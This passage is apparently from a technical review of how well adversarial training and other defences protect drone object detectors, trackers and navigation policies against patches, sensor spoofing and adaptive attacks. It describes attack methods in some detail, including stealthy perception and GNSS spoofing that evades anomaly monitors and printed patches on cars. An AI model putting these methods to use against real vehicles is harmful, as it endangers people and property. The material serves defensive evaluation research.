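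Some drone results are suspect in the same way. The attack on Kose and Zhou's disaster classifier looked too weak even against the undefended network. AVTrack, the drone tracker that skips layers, has abrupt jumps much like those of thermometer encoding, which may be why older attacks had little effect on it.

### Why PGD training survived

When Athalye and colleagues attacked the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, it kept 47% accuracy, about what its designers had measured. PGD training adds nothing to the network that would disrupt the gradient, and the attack used in training was already close to the strongest anyone could find. Still, 47% is a modest result, because the network misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

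By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke every one. Designers had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the designers' attempts, but no single attack worked on all thirteen defences. The team concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

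Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the training attack was too weak to find the remaining adversarial examples. A drone developer who puts an image-cleaning step in front of a hardened detector could run into the same problem. The training attack should go through the cleaning step and the detector together, as it does in AADN.

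### What the standard benchmark measures in 2026

RobustBench ranks robust image classifiers using AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. A fixed test makes the scores comparable, but designers may fit their defences to it. The maintainers therefore also accept results from adaptive attacks and aim to show the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

In July 2026 Bunzel counted 98 models in the main CIFAR10 ranking, none of them newer than 2024. The most robust had 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images. Its accuracy under attack is a large improvement on the 47% from 2018, with the same limit of 8/255 on pixel changes. But the four rankings Bunzel used cover only classifiers and changes spread across the whole image, so a high rank is weak evidence about how a drone's object detector would perform against a printed patch on a car.

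### Five rounds of patches against YOLOv10

Bayer and colleagues built patches to hide people from YOLOv10, trained the detector on those patches, then built new patches against the hardened detector, and continued for five rounds of hardening. They ran four versions of the experiment, with either one or three new training patches per round, and with or without the patches from earlier rounds. They tested each detector on four more patches, which they built in the same way and kept out of training.

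The score was average precision (AP) for people in COCO photographs, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than the usual threshold of 0.5. Hardening had almost no effect on AP for clean images, which stayed at 0.58 to 0.59 throughout. Plain grey patches lowered AP to about 0.52 by covering part of each person.

In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no earlier ones, the adversarial patches lowered AP by another 0.10 on average and 0.16 at worst. That leaves an AP of about 0.42. The pattern therefore lowered AP more than the covering did, even though most of the detectors had trained on patches.

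The 0.10 is an average over every pairing of detector and patch, apparently including the unhardened detector, so it isn't the score of a hardened detector facing a patch built for it. Each person in the test images also had only a 50% chance of carrying a patch, so the effect on someone who did carry one was probably larger than the average suggests.

With three new patches per round, the detectors coped better with later patches but lost some robustness to the previous round's patches. Keeping the earlier patches in the training set solved this problem, and detectors trained on three new patches per round plus all earlier ones scored highest overall. Their higher scores could reflect stronger detectors or weaker patches. Bayer and colleagues interpret a separate test on other detectors as a sign of weaker patches, in which case part of the apparent gain isn't robustness.

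In that separate test, the team tried the patches on 21 ordinary detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families. When training included earlier patches, the patches from later rounds tended to degrade these detectors more too, though the trend was uneven. An attacker who develops a patch against a hardened detector may therefore produce one that also works better on unprotected detectors.

The attacker needs less computing time than the developer. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to make on a powerful graphics card, and an attacker needs only one that works. A developer who builds three patches per round for five rounds needs about 52 hours for the patches alone, plus five training runs of 100 passes through COCO.

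### Would richer training have done better?

Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone cannot efficiently harden a detector against these patches, because it only partly restored the scores. But their training differed from the attack in ways that probably made the defence look worse.

| | Patches in training | Patches in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Width, as a share of the box's shorter side | 75–90% | 30–60% when built, 50% when tested |
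| Variation | Size and position only | Built to survive changes of colour, angle and perspective |
| Number of patterns | 1 to 15 | 4 new ones for each detector |

The detector never trained on a patch of the size it faced in the test, a mismatch that Bayer and colleagues warn about. They also say they weren't looking for the best settings. The detector trained on only fifteen patterns, while PBCAT kept building new patches during training and roughly doubled average precision under an adaptive attack. PBCAT used a different detector and scoring method, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that variety in the training patches matters a great deal.

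The study is therefore good evidence that training on a small stored set of patches doesn't stop an adaptive attacker, but weaker evidence about adversarial training in general. All its images show people from ground level. A car roof seen from a drone is flat and varies less in shape than a person, which could make defence easier, but it covers fewer pixels.

### When the attacker switches to another kind of change

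The patches in that contest were newer versions of an attack the detector had trained on. An attacker can also switch to a kind of attack that training didn't include. The two-input model from earlier shows why this can work. It reports a car if its score is above zero, and the clean input is (1, 1). The table gives the worst-case score for two sets of weights, both of which score 1 without an attack.

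| What the attacker may change | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs, by up to 0.6 each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Either input, but only one, by up to 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| One input by up to 1.5 and the other by up to 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The top row is like a faint change to the whole image, and the middle row is like a patch. Training against faint changes does not favour one set of weights over the other, but a patch defeats (1, 0), which relies on a single input. The weights (0.5, 0.5) survive either attack alone but fail when the attacker combines the two attacks.

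Real networks have the same gap. Athalye and colleagues note that training against a limit on each pixel gives only limited robustness to attacks limited by another measure, such as the total size of the change. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap between such measures of 23.5 percentage points, averaged over ten robust CIFAR10 classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) accepts that adversarial training has held up in tests, but lists its failure to carry over to other kinds of attack as a main limitation. In the PBCAT tests, a detector trained only on faint changes gained some protection against patches, but much less than one trained on both. Most of the robust flight policies in Panda and colleagues' tests also failed under kinds of spoofing that were not in their training.

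*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks detectors that combine a visible-light image with an infrared one, using patches that exploit the detectors' reliance on the two images matching. On DroneVehicle, a collection of such image pairs taken from drones, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against an undefended YOLOv8. Adversarial training cut this to 52.1%, compared with 73.3% for removing noise from the detector's internal features and 74.5% for cleaning the input.

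Adversarial training was clearly the best of these defences, but 52.1% of the attacks still worked. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another test in the same study gives an attack success rate of 88.9% for the undefended YOLOv8. If the patches were made using the undefended detector, an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

### Patches combined with camera noise

A drone flying at dusk may film an adversarial patch through a noisy camera. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested this combination on ten ordinary image classifiers, using ten existing patches and three types of noise. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the classifiers. Gaussian noise slightly changes every pixel, while impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white.

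| Classifier | Clean | Patch | Patch and Gaussian noise | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2, designed for small devices | 78.1 | 51.6 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 60.9 | 19.7 | 12.5 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 85.1 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 62.8 |

These accuracy figures don't include a column for noise without a patch, so they can't show how much of the fall comes from combining noise with the patch. The attack success rates are more useful. For MobileNet-V2, success rose from 4% with the patch alone to between 24% and 31% with noise added. The success rate probably includes only images that get the label the patch was designed to produce, since the classifier got far more than 4% of the patched images wrong. Noise alone would rarely produce that label, so it seems to help the patch.

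Kumar and Agarwal also trained separate classifiers to detect patches. They found that the image features that worked best on patches seen in training were not the ones that worked best on new patches. They didn't test adversarial training, and they used photographs taken from the ground. But the result is a reason to add camera noise to patched training images, and to test a hardened detector on images with both patches and noise.

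### An attacker who can only query the detector

Keeping a hardened model secret doesn't fully prevent an attacker from adapting to it, because the attacker may be able to learn from its outputs. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) built patches using only the boxes and confidence scores that a detector returned. Their method adjusts the patch after each output and enlarges it only when progress stalls.

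The patch attack suppressed the original top detection in 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for the transformer-based YOLOS. The median patch on YOLOv5 covered about 8% of the image. The number of queries needed is less clear, since the study gives the median for YOLOv5 as both 49 and 1,079.

None of the three detectors had a defence, so the study shows that this kind of attacker is realistic but not how well a hardened detector would resist one. The method also fits each patch to a single image, which suits a still photograph better than a drone's changing view. A small printed-patch test with a bottle gave mixed results. In one of four conditions, YOLOv5 still detected a bottle with a confidence of 0.81 but put the box in the wrong place.

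### Patches that follow a target in a simulator

In work on navigation, "adaptive" can instead describe a patch whose position and size follow the target from frame to frame. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) use the word this way in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*. They were mostly at Stevens Institute of Technology, and they tested Ad_YOLO+, which detects patches as a separate class. Its training set combined COCO with patched drone images from VisDrone, and four fifths of each training batch was clean.

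In a test in the AirSim simulator, one detector found the target car, and software pasted a patch over 30% of the car's bounding box. Ad_YOLO+ then had to find the patched car for the tracking controller. The team reports that Ad_YOLO+ had an average precision of 71.4 for tracked targets, compared with 8.8 for YOLOv5s, and that the controller kept following its target.

The patches adapted to the target's movement but not to the defence, because they were made using ordinary YOLOv5 models. The comparison with YOLOv5s also favours Ad_YOLO+, which builds on YOLOv5x, the largest version in the study, while YOLOv5s is one of the smallest. Gu and colleagues found that their patches transferred poorly between YOLOv5 versions, so an unhardened YOLOv5x might have resisted many of the same patches and would be a fairer baseline.

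The team calls part of the robustness "provable" and reports a score of about 80% for a stationary target. A guarantee would cover every patch of a given size, but this score falls when the patches come from other image collections, and Ad_YOLO+ failed to detect some of those patches at all. The figure is better treated as a measured accuracy on particular patches. An attacker might do better without targeting Ad_YOLO+, just by using a patch made from different photographs.

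### Which drone studies attacked their own defence?

Few of the drone studies built an attack against the complete defended system. The table covers both adversarial training and the alternatives to it.

| Study | Defence | Did the attack target the defended system? |
|---|---|---|
| *ARMOR* | Car detector trained on random patches | Yes for digital patches, no for printed ones |
| Tian and colleagues | Adversarially trained DroNet | Apparently, but with no limit on the size of the change |
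| Kose and Zhou | Adversarially trained disaster classifier | Unclear, and the attack looks weak |
| Gu and colleagues | Detector trained to report patches | No, the patches came from ordinary detectors |
| Pathak and colleagues | Network that restores patched vehicles | No, only the detector behind it |
| Jia and colleagues | Network that cleans video for a tracker | Apparently not, only the tracker |
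| Zongo and colleagues | Robust policy for keeping drones apart | Apparently not, the adversary used a critic from before hardening |
| Panda and colleagues | Robust policy for avoiding obstacles | Not in the spoofing tests, which used fixed rules |

*ARMOR* has the most convincing test because the team tried several versions of the adaptive attack, but the team trained its detector on random patches. Gu and colleagues trained on optimised patches and used drone images, but they never built a new patch against the hardened detector.

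## Do gains measured on images or in simulation carry over to flight?

A limited search found no flight test of an adversarially trained drone model, so the evidence is indirect. Printing an adversarial patch can remove most of its effect or almost none. A score averaged over single frames is also a poor measure of how long a drone will go without detecting an object, and adversarial training can't address some kinds of attack on a flying drone.

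### From a pasted patch to a printed one

A digital test pastes the patch into the image in exact colours and at a chosen size. When the patch is printed and used outdoors, the printer changes its colours, sunlight and shade change its contrast, and the drone's height and angle change its size and shape in the image. Motion blurs both the patch and the car. These effects often weaken the attack, but they also make objects without patches harder to detect, as ARMOR's low scores on blurred, unpatched toy cars showed.

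Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, studied how much of a patch's effect remains after printing. They attacked a YOLOv3 car detector with a patch on the roof or strips on the ground along two or three sides of the car. Their digital results are new, but Du and colleagues had already published the printed results. Du's team also ran its own digital tests, which are a fairer comparison for the printed results. The table shows the average fall in objectness score on the side street.

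| Patch | Digital, Woo and Lee | Digital, Du and colleagues | Printed, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, on the roof | 73% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Adversarial, strips on three sides | 86% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Random pixels, on the roof | 29% | 29% | Not tested |
| Random pixels, strips on three sides | 21% | 22% | Not tested |

The roof patch worked about as well in print as on screen, while the strips lost 30% to 70% of their effect. Woo and Lee suggest this is because a roof patch moves with the car, whereas strips depend on their exact position around it. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it, and the printed results cover only two cars on this street.

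Which patch works better in digital tests also depends on the measure. The strips lowered objectness more than the roof patch did, but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more, from 56.2 to 6.0, while the strips lowered it to 7.5. Similarly, patches that Woo and Lee built with simulated weather lowered objectness less but mAP more than those built without it, so their conclusion that simulated weather doesn't help the attacker holds only for objectness.

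Even random strips beside the car cut mAP from 56.2 to 27.3, so the detector was evidently using the car's surroundings. Woo and Lee therefore recommend that adversarial training include patches around objects as well as on them. PBCAT, by contrast, places its training patches only inside the object's box.

All of these tests attacked undefended detectors. If printing weakens an attack, a hardened detector has less damage to prevent. For example, a digital patch might lower an ordinary detector's score from 90 to 20 and a hardened one's from 87 to 60, so hardening gains 40 points under attack. If printing halved the damage to both, the scores would be 55 and 73.5, and the gain would fall to 18.5 points. Hardening would still lose three points on clean images, so it would raise the average score only if more than about 14% of images were attacked, up from 7% with the digital patch.

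### Many frames of the same object

A drone usually films an object for many frames and may need to detect it in only one of them. If an attack hides the object in 60% of frames, and the outcome in each frame is independent, the chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames (0.4 seconds at 25 frames per second) is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

But consecutive frames show the same printed patch in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle, so if it works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. Suppose the patch still hides the object in 60% of frames overall, and when the detector misses the object in one frame, it misses it in the next 90% of the time. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 0.6 × 0.9⁹, or 23%. If the patch either works for the whole pass or doesn't work at all, the chance is 60%.

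This also matters for judging a defence. The table shows the chance of ten misses in a row if hardening halves the share of missed frames.

| How misses cluster | Ordinary detector, 60% missed | Hardened detector, 30% missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 0.6% | 0.0006% |
| 90% chance that another miss follows | 23% | 12% |
| The patch works throughout or not at all | 60% | 30% |

Hardening makes a run of ten misses about a thousand times less likely if the frames are independent, but only halves the risk if they are strongly related. The single-frame score is the same in every row.

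Du's drone footage suggests that the related cases are closer to reality. The roof patch's effect varied widely among the three cars in the car park, so some cars were probably much more likely than others to go undetected for long stretches. Du and colleagues measured the share of frames in which the detector found each car, but not how long it lost each car at a time. Their 1,084 frames with patches amount to only about 43 seconds of video, and the effective sample size for predicting how a patch will work on another car is closer to the number of cars, three, than to the number of frames.

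Woo and Lee suggest looking for unusual changes in a detector's response from frame to frame. That could catch a patch that works intermittently, but if a car stays hidden from the moment it enters the picture, the software has no earlier detection to compare against.

### When the drone acts on the error

In flight, a wrong output changes what the camera films next, and the flight controller can then correct the error or make it worse. For example, two systems that both start with a 10-centimetre error would get the same score in a test on single stored images. After ten control steps in flight, the error would be about 1 centimetre if it shrinks by 20% at each step, but about 62 centimetres if it grows by 20%.

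An attacker can also exploit this loop without setting off an alarm. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) simulated a quadcopter that used a downward-facing camera to follow or land on a marker on a moving vehicle. Anomaly detectors checked whether the sensor data fitted the drone's expected motion. The attacker could alter the camera images and the GPS and motion-sensor readings.

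The attack lets the drone drift slowly, in a way that fits its normal flight dynamics. It hides the drift by shifting the sensor readings to match the intended path and redrawing the marker where the camera would have seen it from that path. The controller therefore detects no error to correct.

The drone was up to 3 metres off course when following the vehicle and up to 1 metre off when landing. At those distances, the vehicle left the camera's view. Across ten runs of each task, two anomaly detectors raised alarms about 1% of the time, the same as without an attack.

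Altering only the images worked much less well, because the other sensors still showed the drone's real motion. In one task, a 0.4-metre deviation set off one of the detectors 79% of the time, and a deviation of 0.6 metres or more always set off both. (The paper's text and captions disagree about which task this was.)

Adversarial training wouldn't stop the full attack, even if the marker detector in this study, which wasn't a neural network, were replaced with one. Adversarial training relies on altered images keeping their correct labels, but the false image in this attack shows the marker in a different place. Suppose the marker is 3 metres to the left, but the attacker supplies the image that a drone directly above it would film. The network would have to output "3 metres left" during the attack and "directly below" for the same image in normal flight, and training can't make it give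 different outputs for identical inputs.

The drone needs some information that the attacker can't alter, such as a reading from a protected sensor. But this attacker needs access to the camera and sensor data, and a good model of the drone's motion. Against someone who can change only the image, adversarial training could complement the anomaly detector. The detector would catch large deviations, and an adversarially trained network might reduce the smaller ones it tends to miss. Khazraei and colleagues didn't test this combination.

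Training a policy on altered inputs also does not prepare it for the overwritten commands that Salehi and Pattabiraman studied, because the policy's inputs look normal throughout.

### Searching for false positions that pass the drone's checks

A drone's position estimator predicts where the drone should be from its motion sensors, then corrects the prediction with satellite readings. A consistency check flags readings that are too far from the prediction. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* presented a way to search for GNSS spoofing that passes this check but still ruins the flight. The search works as follows:

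1. It simulates flights under a range of spoofing patterns and records how much mission reward each one costs and how often the check flags it.
2. It fits a statistical model to these results and uses the model to choose which patterns to simulate next.
3. It keeps each pattern that no other pattern beats on both harm and stealth, then tests these again on new flights in case they did well by luck.

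The two patterns chosen for the final tests cut mission success from about 98% to 28–29% and raised the median collision rate from 2% to 70–72%. Mission success was 45%, 59% and 67% under three conventional spoofing patterns. Detectors that examined the estimator's errors did little better than guessing on the new patterns. Monitors that looked for unusual navigation data raised an alarm in only about 10% to 20% of attacked flights.

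The policy had no adversarial training, so these figures don't show how well a hardened one would do. The paper's analysis does suggest where training could help. For a small false shift δ in the satellite position,

change in the drone's action ≈ *J* · *G* · *K* · δ

*K* measures how strongly the estimator follows the satellite reading, *G* converts the estimated position and speed into the policy's inputs, and *J* measures how strongly the policy reacts to those inputs. Adversarial training can reduce *J*, but it leaves *G* and *K* unchanged. It can't reduce *J* to zero, because the policy would then not respond to the drone's position.

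The same search could test a hardened policy more severely than the fixed spoofing rules that Panda and colleagues used for their curriculum policy. Researchers would have to rerun it against that policy, as with any adaptive attack. The results would still come from a simulator, and the paper leaves tests on physical drones to future work.

### What testers check now

HEART is IBM Research's open-source library for testing models against attacks. Its *DoD Tutorial* (here short for "Drone Object Detection") gives an idea of how testers work. In it, a fictional engineer at the US Department of Defense attacks a detector on five VisDrone images, then adds JPEG compression to remove the attack's changes. The detector's mAP is 1.0 without an attack, 0.085 under attack and 0.274 under attack with compression.

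The detector starts with a perfect score because the answer key is its own confident output on the same five images, so a car it missed doesn't count as an error. The attack is also weak, because its settings allow only one step, even though its name in HEART is PGD.

The tutorial acknowledges that the attack used to test the defence targets the detector without compression, because the library can't compute gradients through the compression step. The published code also replaces the answer key with the detector's output on attacked images before scoring the defence. If the code is run in order, the rise from 0.085 to 0.274 compares scores from two different answer keys, so it isn't a reliable measure of recovery.

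The tutorial then tests what it calls an adaptive attack, a patch pasted near the corner of one image, and the engineer judges the result by eye. The patch is adaptive in the sense that compression is less likely to remove it, but the code builds it against the undefended detector. The tutorial lists adversarial training among HEART's features and imports the code for it, but never runs it.

Five images are reasonable for a software tutorial, but testing on them alone shows nothing about video, printed patches or how the drone responds to an error. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* describes another toolkit that could fill part of this gap by simulating realistic changes in imaging conditions. However, its developers say in NRTK's *Validation and Trust* that it works best on still images and that video support is still in development. They also warn that adding effects one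 after another may not reproduce what happens when blur and noise occur together.

Larger exercises are planned or under way. DARPA (2025), the US military's research agency, said in a briefing that attacks on AI had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". In its SABER programme, unrelated to the driving study of the same name, DARPA plans to have its teams repeatedly attack autonomous ground and aerial systems in realistic conditions. The first operational exercise uses ground vehicles, according to AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association.

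### The closest evidence from real flights

Researchers have tested attacks on undefended drones in flight, and Jia and colleagues ran their video-cleaning network on a drone's onboard computer. *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection* (2024) comes closest to a flight test of adversarial training. It studied a detector that helps aircraft see and avoid each other. Fine-tuning the detector on synthetic images with added corruptions improved its performance in real flight experiments.

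This result is encouraging because it shows that training on altered images can help in the air. But it is better evidence about bad conditions than about adversarial patches, because those corruptions imitate ordinary image problems, while an attacker looks for the change that most harms a particular detector.

Even a direct flight test would be weak evidence that a defence prevents crashes if it included only ten flights. Xie and colleagues flew each commercial drone ten times, which was enough to show that their attack could work. But a drone with a 20% chance of crashing on each attacked flight would still complete ten flights without a crash about 11% of the time.
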